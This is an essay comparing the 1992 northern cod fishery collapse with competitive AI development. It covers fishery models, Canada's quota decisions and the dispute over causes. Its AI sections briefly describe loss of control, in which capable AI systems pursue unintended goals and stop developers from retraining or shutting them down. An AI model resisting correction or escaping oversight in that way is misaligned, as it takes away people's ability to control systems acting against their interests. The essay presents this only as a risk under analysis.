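# Fishery collapses and AI racing: competing near a threshold no one can locate

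## Shared fish stocks and the comparison with AI racing

A fishery collapses when its fish population shrinks so far that boats have little left to catch. The best-known case is the northern cod, the cod population off southern Labrador, eastern Newfoundland and the northern Grand Bank, where Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Europeans had fished the region for centuries. By the middle of the 1500s, cod made up 60% of the fish eaten in Europe, much of it from the banks of the northwest Atlantic, according to Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024). Companies and states now compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and some of the companies' leaders warn that the competition could end in disaster for everyone. A few writers have noted a similarity between the two. How close it is depends on the details of fish, fleets and AI development.

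### Why fleets overfish a stock they share

Fisheries scientists divide fish into stocks. A stock is a population of one species in one area that is assessed and managed as a unit. Northern cod, for example, are a separate stock from the cod off Iceland. A stock gains weight as young fish join it and grow, and loses weight as fish die. When the gains exceed the losses from natural deaths, a fleet can catch the surplus each year without shrinking the stock.

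How large the surplus is depends on how many fish there are. The usual textbook curve goes back to the biologist Milner Schaefer in 1954:

surplus = r × B × (1 − B/K)

B is the weight of the stock, K the weight at which an unfished stock levels off (its carrying capacity), and r its growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. In an invented stock with K at one million tonnes and r at 0.4, crowding limits the surplus to 36,000 tonnes a year when the stock is at 900,000 tonnes. The surplus is the same when the stock is at 100,000 tonnes, because there are so few breeders. It peaks at 100,000 tonnes a year when the stock is at half its carrying capacity. On this curve, even a badly depleted stock grows back once fishing stops. Continued fishing can still drive it down, and the collapse point is the stock size below which a given level of fishing does so.

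A sole owner of such a stock would have good reason to keep it large, but fleets under open access, where anyone may fish, do not. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 that a fish left in the water is worth almost nothing to the fisher who leaves it, because another boat may take it tomorrow. Suppose ten equal fleets share a stock and one leaves 100 tonnes uncaught, which grow to 130 tonnes by next year. A sole owner would collect all 130, but the fleet that held back collects only a tenth, 13 tonnes, and its rivals get the rest. Even with only two fleets, the one that held back gives up 100 tonnes to get 65. Gordon added that boats will keep joining a profitable fishery until the average boat only covers its costs, so the fleets eventually eliminate the profit as well as the fish.

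The biologist Garrett Hardin popularized the same logic in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In his example, herders share a pasture, and each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing. Game theorists would call the simplest version a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. American Heritage's *cod fishing and collective ownership folly* uses Atlantic cod, now a standard illustration. Hardin's example describes open access, but many communities restrict the use of their commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career documenting the rules that users of pastures, forests and fisheries make for themselves.

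In large sea fisheries the main rule is the total allowable catch, a yearly limit that managers set for each stock. They usually divide it into quotas for countries, fleets or boats. If everyone keeps to the limit, a fleet no longer loses the fish it leaves in the water to a rival. But managers have to base the limit on an estimate of the stock's size. Suppose they want to allow a catch of one fifth of a stock that they believe weighs 500,000 tonnes, so they set the limit at 100,000 tonnes. If the stock really weighs 250,000 tonnes, the fleets will legally take two fifths of it.

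### Racing and loss of control

AI racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals do. Its opposite, pacing, means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several competing firms soon voiced support. Pacing is hard because each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). States reason this way too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" and suggests that China, slightly behind, sees no way to slow down without losing.

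The disaster at issue is mostly loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so a system can end up with tendencies that nobody intended. When a weak system misbehaves, its developers retrain it or switch it off, but a much stronger one might be able to stop them from doing either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the danger rises with capability because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better at escaping control.

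The danger threshold is the level of capability or autonomy beyond which loss of control follows, if such a level exists. Fisheries scientists can study dozens of collapsed stocks, but nobody has yet seen an AI system pass a danger threshold, and estimates of the risk are personal judgments. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, Basu reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Basu finds it more realistic that a few very rich people will use AI they fully control to end democracy.

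### The comparison as an argument

In the following argument for the comparison, "going further" means catching more fish or building more capable AI systems.

1. Beyond some level, the damage is severe and hard to undo.
2. No one can locate that level in advance.
3. Each competitor gains by going further.
4. The damage falls on all of them, whichever one did the most to cause it.
5. So competitors tend to cross the level, though all would rather stop short.

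Not knowing where the threshold lies can make it harder for competitors to stop in time. If everyone knew exactly where ruin began, stopping just short of it could be in each competitor's own interest, because the next step would ruin whoever took it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of students, who mostly avoided the threshold when they knew where it was and mostly failed to when its position was uncertain.

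A competitor gains from going further only if the benefit exceeds its own share of the added risk. The benefit is a larger catch for a fleet and a lead over rivals for an AI company. In Gan's model, each lab benefits from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. Three racing labs in the model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and fitted the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The 69 months is the model's own output, but it depends on those assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

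AI firms may race even when they would all prefer to stop short. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that, above a certain number of competitors, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. RAND, the American research institute, also modelled the choice of whether to accelerate, and concluded that incentives will favour speed until someone designs ways to coordinate that rest on a shared understanding of the risks. In that situation a company might sincerely ask for a limit that it would never adopt alone, as a skipper might vote for a quota. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that common constraints relieve the pressure on AI firms to give up safety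 to keep pace.

These models of AI racing support the claims about incentives better than the claim about a hidden threshold. Gan's model has no threshold, only a hazard that rises with capability and speed and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Fudenberg and Koh's model has one, but both firms know where it is. Anyone who uses the fishery comparison has to argue separately that AI has a danger threshold and that its position is unknown.

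### Who has compared fisheries with AI

There seems to be no sustained published treatment of the cod collapse as a model for AI racing. The main link between the two is theory that applies to both. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) list other problems with the same structure as climate negotiations. One is the negotiation of fishery quotas, which the world's 17 regional fishery management organisations do routinely. Barrett and Dannenberg note that many species have a critical minimum population whose value nobody knows. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models AI as an activity that threatens all the competitors once it passes an unknown threshold. His historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

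Direct comparisons between fishery collapses and AI racing are brief. A long catalogue of historical precedents for superintelligence risk, published in January 2026, has one paragraph on North Atlantic cod, between factory farming and deforestation, with an assertion that the AI race has the same structure but no further analysis. RealClimate (2009) had already used the Newfoundland cod fishery in the climate debate, against the argument that one party's cuts are pointless because they would only delay a collapse by a few years. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies Gordon's and Schaefer's fishery model to groups of AI agents that draw on a shared energy supply. It studies AI systems as the fishers, which is a separate question from whether their makers behave like fishers.

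Most people who draw an analogy to AI racing choose nuclear weapons. Kluth does, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likens the AI race to the Cold War arms race. Some have also used the commons label, as in the title of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020).

The forum thread *AI development is a tragedy of the commons* compares AI development to an overfished pond, then points out a flaw in the comparison. One person's overfishing never improves anyone else's catch, whereas one firm's better AI probably does benefit the other people who use it, up to some critical point. A commenter called the "tragedy of the commons" label a stretch because it is unclear what the resource is, how to quantify it, how use reduces it, or what replenishes it.

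The commenter is right that nobody can measure the remaining margin of safety in tonnes, but Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a possible counterpart to the replenishment of fish stocks. In the model, the safety threshold rises at a steady rate as safety research and institutions improve, and firms that advance no faster than the threshold run no risk. These firms are similar to a fleet that catches only the stock's surplus growth. However, the steady rise is an assumption about safety research, while fish stocks have a much longer record of replenishing themselves.

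The most developed objection comes from an essayist who, in *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), uses overfishing as a contrast to AGI. The essayist ranks four outcomes from a single competitor's point of view, with 4 as the best:

| Outcome | Overfishing, short run | Overfishing, long run | AGI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
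| Neither holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this competitor holds back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Overfishing is a prisoners' dilemma in the short run, but the essayist argues that it becomes a coordination game in the long run, in which each player wants to cooperate if the others do. Fishing nations meet every year and can punish cheating, and they gain less from cheating as the stock shrinks. The race to AGI lacks these correctives. Capability does not run out with use, the race may have only one round, and rivals cannot see each other's leads or safety failures, whereas "a collapsing fishery is something everyone can see". The essayist sees one exception. Winning is only worthwhile if the winner keeps control of what it has built, so if racing makes losing control more likely, and the racers come to believe this, holding back together becomes the better choice for them too.

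The point about depletion is strong, and it counts against simply applying lessons from cod to AI. The point about visibility is weaker. Barrett and Dannenberg stress that no one can observe a fish stock directly, and that catches may give no sign of an approaching crash. If the damage is hard to undo, competitors who learn from it learn too late. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a classroom game in which students ran competing fishing fleets while a computer program tracked the fish. As in a real fishery, the players could judge the stock only from their catches. They always destroyed it, even when they had already discussed the tragedy of the commons.

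## How the northern cod fishery collapsed

Northern cod collapsed twice in 25 years. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, trawlers from a dozen foreign countries fished the stock down with no effective limit on their catch. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, and the stock partly recovered. Canadian boats were doing most of the fishing when it collapsed again, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. The usual picture of states racing each other for fish fits the 1960s far better than the 1980s.

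### The trawler fleets of the 1960s

*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), which the Canadian government commissioned, reconstructed catches back to 1850. In the century before 1950, boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes a year, and always less than 350,000, and the stock showed no obvious sign of shrinking. Most Newfoundland fishers worked close to shore with traps, hooks and nets that stayed in one place. They could catch only the cod that swam into shallow water to feed in summer, so they could not reach the fish that stayed in deep water.

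Large trawlers ended that protection in the 1950s. They dragged their nets through the deep water where cod gather in dense groups to spawn, and some froze the catch on board. Catches rose above 600,000 tonnes a year and peaked at about 800,000 in 1968. Baird, Bishop and Murphy's *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* lists twelve foreign countries that reported catches that year, led by Portugal (152,000 tonnes), Spain (131,000) and the Soviet Union (118,000). Canada reported about 120,000.

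An international commission was responsible for the stock, but until 1973 it mainly regulated the size of the mesh in nets, believing that a stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. Its first catch limits were too high to restrain the fleets. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for the Canadian Parliament, gives a limit of 657,000 tonnes for 1974, when the fleets caught about 372,000.

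Fisheries scientists measure the pressure of fishing on a stock as fishing mortality, F, and deaths from all other causes as natural mortality, M. Both are yearly rates, and together they determine the share of the stock that boats catch in a year:

share caught = F/(F + M) × (1 − e^−(F + M))

With M at 0.2, the usual assumption for cod, an F of 0.2 means that boats catch about 16% of the fish large enough to catch. An F of 0.45 means 33%, and an F of 1.0 means 58%. According to Baird and colleagues, F for northern cod came close to 1.0 in the mid-1970s. Rice, in *Northern Cod*, puts the total weight of cod aged three and over at just over 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s and about 500,000 tonnes by the mid-1970s.

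### Canada takes control

On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and it cut how much foreign fleets could catch there. The total catch fell to 138,000 tonnes in 1978. By 1984 the stock had grown to about two and a half times its low point.

Canada set its target fishing rate (F) at a level called F0.1. As fishing increases, the total weight caught from each generation of fish rises and then levels off. F0.1 is the rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod, F0.1 is 0.2, but until 1983 managers aimed for 0.16 to let the stock rebuild. They wanted the spawning stock biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, to reach 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes, and in 1983 they thought it had. Scientists later estimated that it was about 400,000 tonnes in 1988.

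Harris found that the real fishing rate had been at least double the target since 1977. Scientists had overestimated the stock, partly because they trusted the rising catch rates of trawlers that were getting better at finding fish. The stock still grew for some years because several large generations of young fish joined it.

Meanwhile the Canadian fleet expanded to catch the fish that everyone expected. Its catch of northern cod rose from about 36,000 tonnes in 1974 to 214,000 in 1983 and 242,000 in 1988. Companies borrowed heavily for boats and processing plants, and by 1981 the industry was in serious financial trouble. The government responded by appointing a federal task force under Michael Kirby, which projected that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The quota for all countries together never exceeded 266,000 tonnes in the 1980s.

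The federal government managed the fish and licensed the fishers, while the province of Newfoundland licensed the processing plants and helped fishers buy boats. Harris warned that when a plant is built on optimistic forecasts, its owners and workers press for larger quotas because they need the fish.

### European fleets outside the limit

The continental shelf extends beyond 200 miles in places, including two parts of the Grand Bank known as the Nose and the Tail. Emery reports that only about 3% to 5% of northern cod were outside the 200-mile limit on average over the year. But the fish moved back and forth across it, so boats on the Nose could catch far more than that share.

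The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which has regulated fishing beyond the limit since 1979, declared a moratorium on northern cod there from 1986. Spain and Portugal, which had large fleets, joined the European Community that year. NAFO members could object to a decision and then set their own quotas, and the Community did so. It argued that its boats had a right to fish in international waters, where they had fished for centuries. It also argued that NAFO could not justify a ban outside the limit while Canada fished the same stock inside it.

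Foreign countries had allocations of 9,500 tonnes in the northern cod area for 1986 but reported catching 66,583. In 1987, with the same allocation, they reported about 36,000 tonnes. The true figures may have been higher. Canadian patrols estimated that Community boats caught 41,900 tonnes of cod on the Nose in 1991, while the Community's own provisional figure was about 40% lower. In September 1992, two months after Canada closed its fishery, the Community agreed for the first time not to fish northern cod outside the limit in the following year.

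### The warnings and the quotas

Inshore fishers began to question the official estimates as early as 1985. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. They concluded that the trawlers were taking fish that would otherwise have come to the coast. In 1986 George Winters, a scientist in the federal fisheries department, wrote a paper suggesting that the department's stock estimates were significantly wrong. The department filed the paper away, according to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a Memorial University report from 2000.

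That same year, an association of inshore fishers hired three biologists to check the department's work. The biologists concluded, in what became known as the Keats report, that boats had been catching 30% to 50% of the available fish each year instead of the intended 20%. The department dismissed the report as superficial.

The criticism continued, and in 1987 the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set up a task group under the fisheries scientist Lee Alverson. The group agreed that the department had persistently underestimated fishing mortality and overestimated the stock's growth. But its own estimate of the stock was also too high. In the winter of 1988–89, government scientists recalculated the stock's size as about two thirds of what the department and the Alverson group had each estimated in 1987.

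The scientists now advised that to fish at F0.1 in 1989, the fleets would have to catch no more than 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. Siddon set the quota at 235,000, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Four days later the government appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, a historian and the president of Memorial University.

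Harris's panel reported in February 1990 that F was at least 0.45. It wanted the government to cut F to 0.30 immediately and to 0.20 as soon as feasible, which would have halved the share of the stock that boats caught each year. Even at 0.30, the panel expected the stock to recover so slowly that a natural fluctuation might send it back into decline. But the panel wrote that the stock's survival was not under immediate threat. Neither Harris nor the earlier critics claimed to know how small the stock could get before it collapsed.

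Bernard Valcourt, the new minister, accepted most of the panel's 29 recommendations in March 1990 but rejected a further cut in that year's quota because of the hardship it would cause. The government also refused to create a joint management board with Newfoundland or to take control of fishing beyond 200 miles on its own authority. Dunne (1990), *Report of the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod*, counts only the last two as refusals, and so counts the panel's most urgent recommendation as accepted even though the government had declined to cut the quota. The government also announced a five-year, $584 million programme of research, surveillance and help for displaced workers.

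Some government scientists still thought the alarm was overdone. In an article from about this time, Rice, who worked for the department, called the public perception of a recent collapse "erroneous". He argued that only the estimates had fallen sharply. The new methods had lowered the figures for every year since the 1970s, so the stock had never been as large as people thought and had not shrunk much since. He believed that unusually many cod had hatched in 1986 and 1987, and he expected the stock to grow if quotas stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

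Here are the advice, the quotas and the catches from 1986 onwards, in thousands of tonnes. The quotas and catches come from Emery, and the catches from 1989 on are provisional.

| Year | Scientific advice | Quota | Catch by all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish at F0.1 | 266 | 251 |
| 1987 | Fish at F0.1 | 256 | 235 |
| 1988 | 266 to 290 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 125 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | Cut F to 0.30 at once (Harris panel) | 199 | 219 |
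| 1991 | Cut F to 0.20 as soon as feasible (Harris panel) | 190 | 150, or 171 by Canadian surveillance |
| 1992 | 50 (June) | 185, then 120 from February | At least 21 by mid-May; closed in July |

The 1988 figure is a range because Baird and colleagues give 266,000 tonnes in their summary and about 290,000 in their text. Either way, that year's quota was in line with the advice, but the advice was wrong. The advice for 1989 was much better, but the fleets caught twice as much as it allowed.

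The quota came down in steps over the next two years. The department also took a gradual approach to other Atlantic groundfish, using a "50% rule" meant to bring fishing rates down to the target over several years. The rule failed, according to the *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic*, a 1993 federal review. Fishing mortality kept rising and the stocks kept shrinking. By 1991, as in 1974, the northern cod quota was no longer restraining the fleets because they could not find enough fish to fill it.

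In February 1992 the government cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, which effectively ended the winter trawler fishery. Canada then asked NAFO's Scientific Council to examine its data. The council met in June, concluded that the stock was at or near its lowest level on record, and advised treating 50,000 tonnes as the F0.1 catch for the year. The spawning stock was now estimated at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million thirty years earlier.

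On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium, which the government later extended for decades. In 1991 the fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly, nine tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. About 19,000 fishers and plant workers qualified for emergency payments of $225 to $406 a week.

### The dispute over causes

Scientists on all sides of the dispute agree that boats overfished northern cod, but they disagree about how much cold water contributed to the collapse and whether the fish moved south in the last years before the closure.

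Cold water could cause a collapse by killing eggs and young fish. The generations that should have been breeding at the time of the collapse would then have been unusually small from the start. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) looked for this in six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. It found no detectable difference between those generations and earlier ones, though by its calculations the test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman) compared 20 stocks on both sides of the ocean. It found that fishing mortality was very high in the years before the collapses, but that the survival of young fish had not been low in the generations due to breed at the time.

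This seems to contradict the government's scientists. Baird and colleagues blamed the decline in the late 1980s on the 1983 and 1984 generations of cod, which they ranked among the smallest in 28 years. But they estimated each generation's size largely from the catch, by adding up the fish that boats landed at each age and allowing for natural deaths. If crews throw small fish overboard, those fish never enter the records, and the generation looks smaller than it was.

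Myers and colleagues found signs that crews were discarding young cod. Estimates from catches showed the number of young cod declining from the early 1980s, while research surveys showed no decline. In all six stocks, young fish also died at higher rates when boats were fishing the adults harder, as would happen if crews were discarding more young fish. The results across the six stocks are strong evidence against a general failure of young cod to survive, but weaker evidence about northern cod alone, because a test of six stocks could miss a few poor years in one.

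Cod became scarce off Labrador in the late 1980s and then progressively further south, and researchers disagreed about whether the fish had moved. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that boats had emptied the northern grounds and then moved on to the southern ones. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) replied that many of the cod had gone south. The southern grounds had gained fish, which should not have happened if the boats had only emptied one area after another.

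At least for a while, cod became more plentiful along a migration route off eastern Newfoundland, where Rose and colleagues had spent years tracking them with echo sounders. Catch rates in their research fishing there quadrupled in 1990, and that June they estimated that the route held about 450,000 tonnes of cod. The following winter the trawlers caught almost nothing in the north, while their catch rates in the south stayed high.

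Rose and colleagues also found that the cod in the south had started to show traits of northern cod. Cod produce antifreeze proteins in their blood in winter, and those from colder northern waters can produce more. Every year the researchers caught cod off southeastern Newfoundland in summer, kept them in tanks over the winter and tested their blood. Between 1980 and 1991, only 3 of the 218 fish tested in March and April had enough antifreeze to lower the freezing point of their blood by more than 0.6°C. Between 1992 and 1995, 40 of 67 did, even though the tanks had been coldest in earlier winters. Young cod from the north cape of the Grand Bank also had more vertebrae on average than cod there used to have, another northern trait.

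The early 1990s were the coldest years in a 60-year record at a measuring station on the inner shelf, and capelin, the small fish that cod feed on, had moved south. The 1993 federal review found that the sizes of five northerly cod stocks, including the northern cod stock itself, had risen and fallen together, while two southern stocks followed a different pattern. A shared climate could explain why the five rose and fell together, but so could shared mistakes, because the same department managed all five with the same target.

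If Rose and colleagues are right, the move made overfishing worse by crowding the remaining cod into the area where the trawlers were concentrating. Their estimate of the cod along the migration route fell from 450,000 tonnes in June 1990 to 100,000 two years later. They do not think the cold water excuses the managers. In their view, boats could sustainably take only about 10% of the stock a year, roughly half the F0.1 rate that Canada was aiming for, so Canada would have been overfishing even if it had hit its target.

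The decline continued after Canada stopped fishing, which is hard to explain by Canadian fishing alone. The estimate fell to 20,000 tonnes in June 1993 and 2,000 in June 1994. Rose and colleagues found the largest remaining group of cod outside the 200-mile limit in 1993, and they point to the boats there as an explanation. But the European Community had agreed not to fish the stock that year, so it is unclear whether boats could account for so large a loss.

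In 1992, NAFO's scientists thought that the growing number of harp seals had probably contributed to the decline but could not account for it. Overall, there is good evidence that fishing reduced the stock and that the fish moved when few were left. It is still uncertain how much of the final drop the cold caused.

### How far the collapse was a race

Foreign fleets took about 85% of the catch in 1968, some 690,000 tonnes. Harris judged that the stock could not sustain even 600,000, so Canada could not have saved it by cutting its own catch. There was no effective limit on the catch, and the fishery was open access much as H. Scott Gordon had described it.

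After 1977 Canada was much closer to being the sole owner that Gordon contrasted with open access. The foreign share of the catch fell from about 27% in 1986 to 16% in 1987 and 10% in 1988. It rose to 29% in 1991, according to Canadian surveillance figures, but by then Canada's own catch had halved. European fishing beyond the limit did real damage and made restraint less attractive to Canadians. Harris even suggested that Canada consider overfishing the Nose and Tail itself, so that the Europeans would find fishing there less profitable and accept stronger rules.

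Canada alone caught 242,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1988. A few months later, its scientists advised a limit of just over half that amount for all countries combined. The government set the 1989 quota 110,000 tonnes above that advice, and foreign fishing pushed the total catch another 18,000 tonnes above the quota. Ministers cited jobs and hardship at home to explain why they had not cut the quota further.

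None of the sources quantifies each party's share of the blame. Rose and colleagues say that foreign fleets began the overfishing and that mainly Canadian fleets continued it through the 1970s and 1980s. Emery lists excessive quotas, cold water and foreign overfishing without ranking them. Harris put the total pressure on the stock at about 365,000 tonnes a year, with foreign boats accounting for at most 100,000. The Memorial University report blames the government most directly, arguing that politicians used weak science to justify quotas they wanted for economic and diplomatic reasons.

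Groups inside Canada also competed for the cod. Inshore fishers and trawler companies accused each other of destroying the stock, and Newfoundland and Nova Scotia both wanted a share. These groups pressed the government for fish, but they did not set the total catch. The comparison with AI assumes that each competitor gains by going further. That describes the trawler fleets of 1968 much better than the minister who set the quota in 1989, who could have cut the catch for almost everyone at once but chose a smaller cut to protect jobs.

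Probe International, a Canadian advocacy group, argues instead in *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) that the collapse would probably never have happened if fishers, companies and communities had held exclusive, permanent rights to the stock, because they would have had much the same reasons to conserve it as a sole owner. Owners might well have cut the catch faster than ministers did after January 1989. Before then, though, they would probably have relied on the same inflated estimates, and many were deep in debt and needed the fish. They would also have had no more power than Canada did over the boats on the Nose and Tail.

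## What a collapse point is, and whether crossing it can be undone

Before 1992 nobody claimed to know how small northern cod could get before the stock collapsed. The answer depended partly on the quota, so no single number would have been right. A stock shrinks whenever boats take more than its yearly growth, so every fixed catch has its own collapse point, and a bigger catch has a higher one. Some stocks may also have a biological threshold, a size below which they shrink even if nobody fishes them. Managers also set a limit reference point, below which they treat a stock as seriously harmed. Canada has lowered this limit for northern cod several times since 2023.

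### How a fixed catch creates a collapse point

Take the invented stock from Schaefer's curve again, with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a growth rate of 0.4 (all amounts in this example are in thousands of tonnes). Suppose managers allow a fixed catch of 84 a year. The stock stays the same size when its surplus equals the catch:

0.4 × B × (1 − B/1,000) = 84

Two stock sizes satisfy the equation, 700 and 300. If a bad year cuts the stock from 700 to 650, the surplus rises to 91, which is more than the catch, and the stock grows back. If a bad year cuts it from 300 to 250, the surplus falls to 75, which is less than the catch, and the stock keeps shrinking. So the stock settles at 700 if it starts above 300, and 300 is the collapse point.

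Other catches give other pairs:

| Fixed yearly catch | Size at which the stock settles | Collapse point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | None |
| 36 | 900 | 100 |
| 84 | 700 | 300 |
| 96 | 600 | 400 |
| 100 | 500, if it starts above that | 500 |
| More than 100 | Nowhere | Every size |

A stock of 350 has a surplus of 91. With a catch of 84, it gains 7 in the first year and eventually reaches 700. With a catch of 96, only 14% higher, the same stock loses 5 in the first year and eventually disappears.

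The decline under the larger quota is slow at first. The stock loses about 9% of its weight in the first five years and is down to 254 after ten. In the seventeenth year there are too few fish to fill the quota. Going back to a catch of 84 after ten years would not save the stock, because its surplus by then is only 76. Managers would have to cut the catch below 76, and the cut would have to be deeper the longer they waited. But a deep enough cut would work at any point before the fish ran out, and closing the fishery would remove the collapse point.

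A fixed catch also takes a growing share of a shrinking stock. In the example, the fleet takes 27% of the stock in the first year and 38% in the eleventh. Myers and colleagues found a similar pattern in the North Atlantic cod stocks they studied, where fishing mortality rose as the stocks collapsed and kept rising until very few fish were left.

Managers can avoid this by setting the catch as a share of the stock. If boats take a share h of the stock each year, the invented stock settles at 1,000 × (1 − h/0.4). A share of 12% gives a stock of 700 and a catch of 84, and a share of 16% gives a stock of 600 and a catch of 96. These results are the same as before, but there is no longer a collapse point. When the stock falls to 350, a 16% share is only 56, well below the surplus of 91, so the stock recovers. However, a fleet that takes 40% or more every year will eventually wipe out the stock,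 however large it is.

This protection depends on how accurately managers estimate the stock. If they always believe the stock is twice its real size, a 16% share becomes 32% of the real stock, and the stock settles at 200 instead of 600. If their estimate doesn't change as the stock falls, the catch doesn't change either, and the collapse point returns. Canada's target for northern cod in the 1980s was a fishing rate, which should have protected the stock this way, but the department's estimates of the stock were much too high.

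The collapse point also moves when conditions in the sea change. If food becomes scarce and the carrying capacity halves to 500, the largest possible surplus falls from 100 to 50. A catch of 84, which was safe for any stock above 300, now destroys a stock of any size.

### Whether cod have a biological threshold

On Schaefer's curve, the growth rate per fish is highest when the stock is smallest, because each fish has more food and space. With depensation, also called an Allee effect, the growth rate per fish instead falls as the stock becomes small. Mild depensation only slows recovery, but strong depensation makes growth negative below some stock size, so the stock keeps declining even after fishing stops.

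This could happen in several ways. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* gives the example of abalone and sea urchins, which may fail to fertilize enough eggs when they live too far apart. Fish that school for protection may be easier prey when the schools are small. Predators can also produce a threshold if they keep eating the same amount as the stock shrinks. If seals ate 36,000 tonnes of the invented stock each year, they would have the same effect as a fixed quota of that size. Below 100,000 tonnes, the stock would shrink even without fishing.

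In *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014) argue that something like this could have happened to cod. Natural mortality rose sharply in many of the collapsed stocks, and in some of them researchers blamed seals. Kuparinen and Hutchings calculate that an increase of that size among adult fish can reverse the usual pattern and make a smaller stock grow more slowly.

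Myers and colleagues concluded in 1996 that a lack of resilience at low numbers did not cause the 20 stocks to collapse. Even in small populations, the spawners could produce many potential replacements. But by then the Canadian stocks had been very small for only a few years.

Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, had a longer record for a neighbouring stock off the south coast of Newfoundland, which managers call 3Ps cod. One of the curves they fitted relates the number of young fish, R, to the weight of the spawning stock, S:

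R = R<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (S<sub>50</sub>/S)<sup>c</sup>)

R<sub>max</sub> is the most young fish the stock can produce, and S<sub>50</sub> is the spawning stock that produces half that number. The exponent c determines how the number of young per tonne of spawners changes as the stock shrinks. Suppose S<sub>50</sub> is 100,000 tonnes and the spawning stock falls from 100,000 tonnes to 10,000. If c is 1, each remaining tonne of spawners produces 1.8 times as many young as before. If c is 2, each tonne produces only a fifth as many as before. The stock shows depensation whenever c is above 1.

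Perälä and colleagues began with the data for 1959 and added one year at a time up to 2017. Until the mid-1970s, curves with and without depensation fitted about equally well. Once the spawning stock became small, the estimated probability of depensation rose above 90% after 1976 and soon reached practically 100%. They put the threshold at about 86,000 or 90,000 tonnes of spawners, depending on the curve, but they could not have found it in the data until the stock was already small.

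The threshold is less exact than those figures suggest. When Perälä and colleagues halved the upper limits on the curve's parameters, their estimates dropped to about 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes. Falling below the threshold also makes recovery harder, but not impossible. The 3Ps stock was down to about 35,000 tonnes in 1993, far below any of these estimates, and it grew again while the fishery was closed. Strong depensation at those levels should have prevented this growth.

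For northern cod, the evidence for depensation is weaker. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO) fitted the same kind of curve to a record going back to 1954. DFO's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reports no clear point below which the stock produced too few young.

Even so, northern cod recovered much more slowly than Schaefer's curve would suggest. If fishing stopped, the invented stock would take about five and a half years to grow from a tenth of its carrying capacity to half. A real cod stock may grow more slowly, but that can't easily explain a delay of decades, and DFO's estimates suggest that deaths among older fish held back the recovery. Natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which 92% of the fish would die in a year. Since 1995 it has averaged 0.47, or about 37% a year, compared with the 18% that scientists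 used to assume.

Hunger probably explains part of this. Capelin collapsed in 1991 and have never returned to their earlier numbers, and DFO found that cod died at higher rates when capelin were scarce. It could not determine how much seals contributed, because their apparent effect on young cod varied with the climate. Some of the deaths that DFO counts as natural may be unreported catches. A shortage of capelin would slow the growth of a large cod stock as well as a small one, so the slow recovery is poor evidence that northern cod had fallen below a biological threshold.

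### How Canada's limit moved

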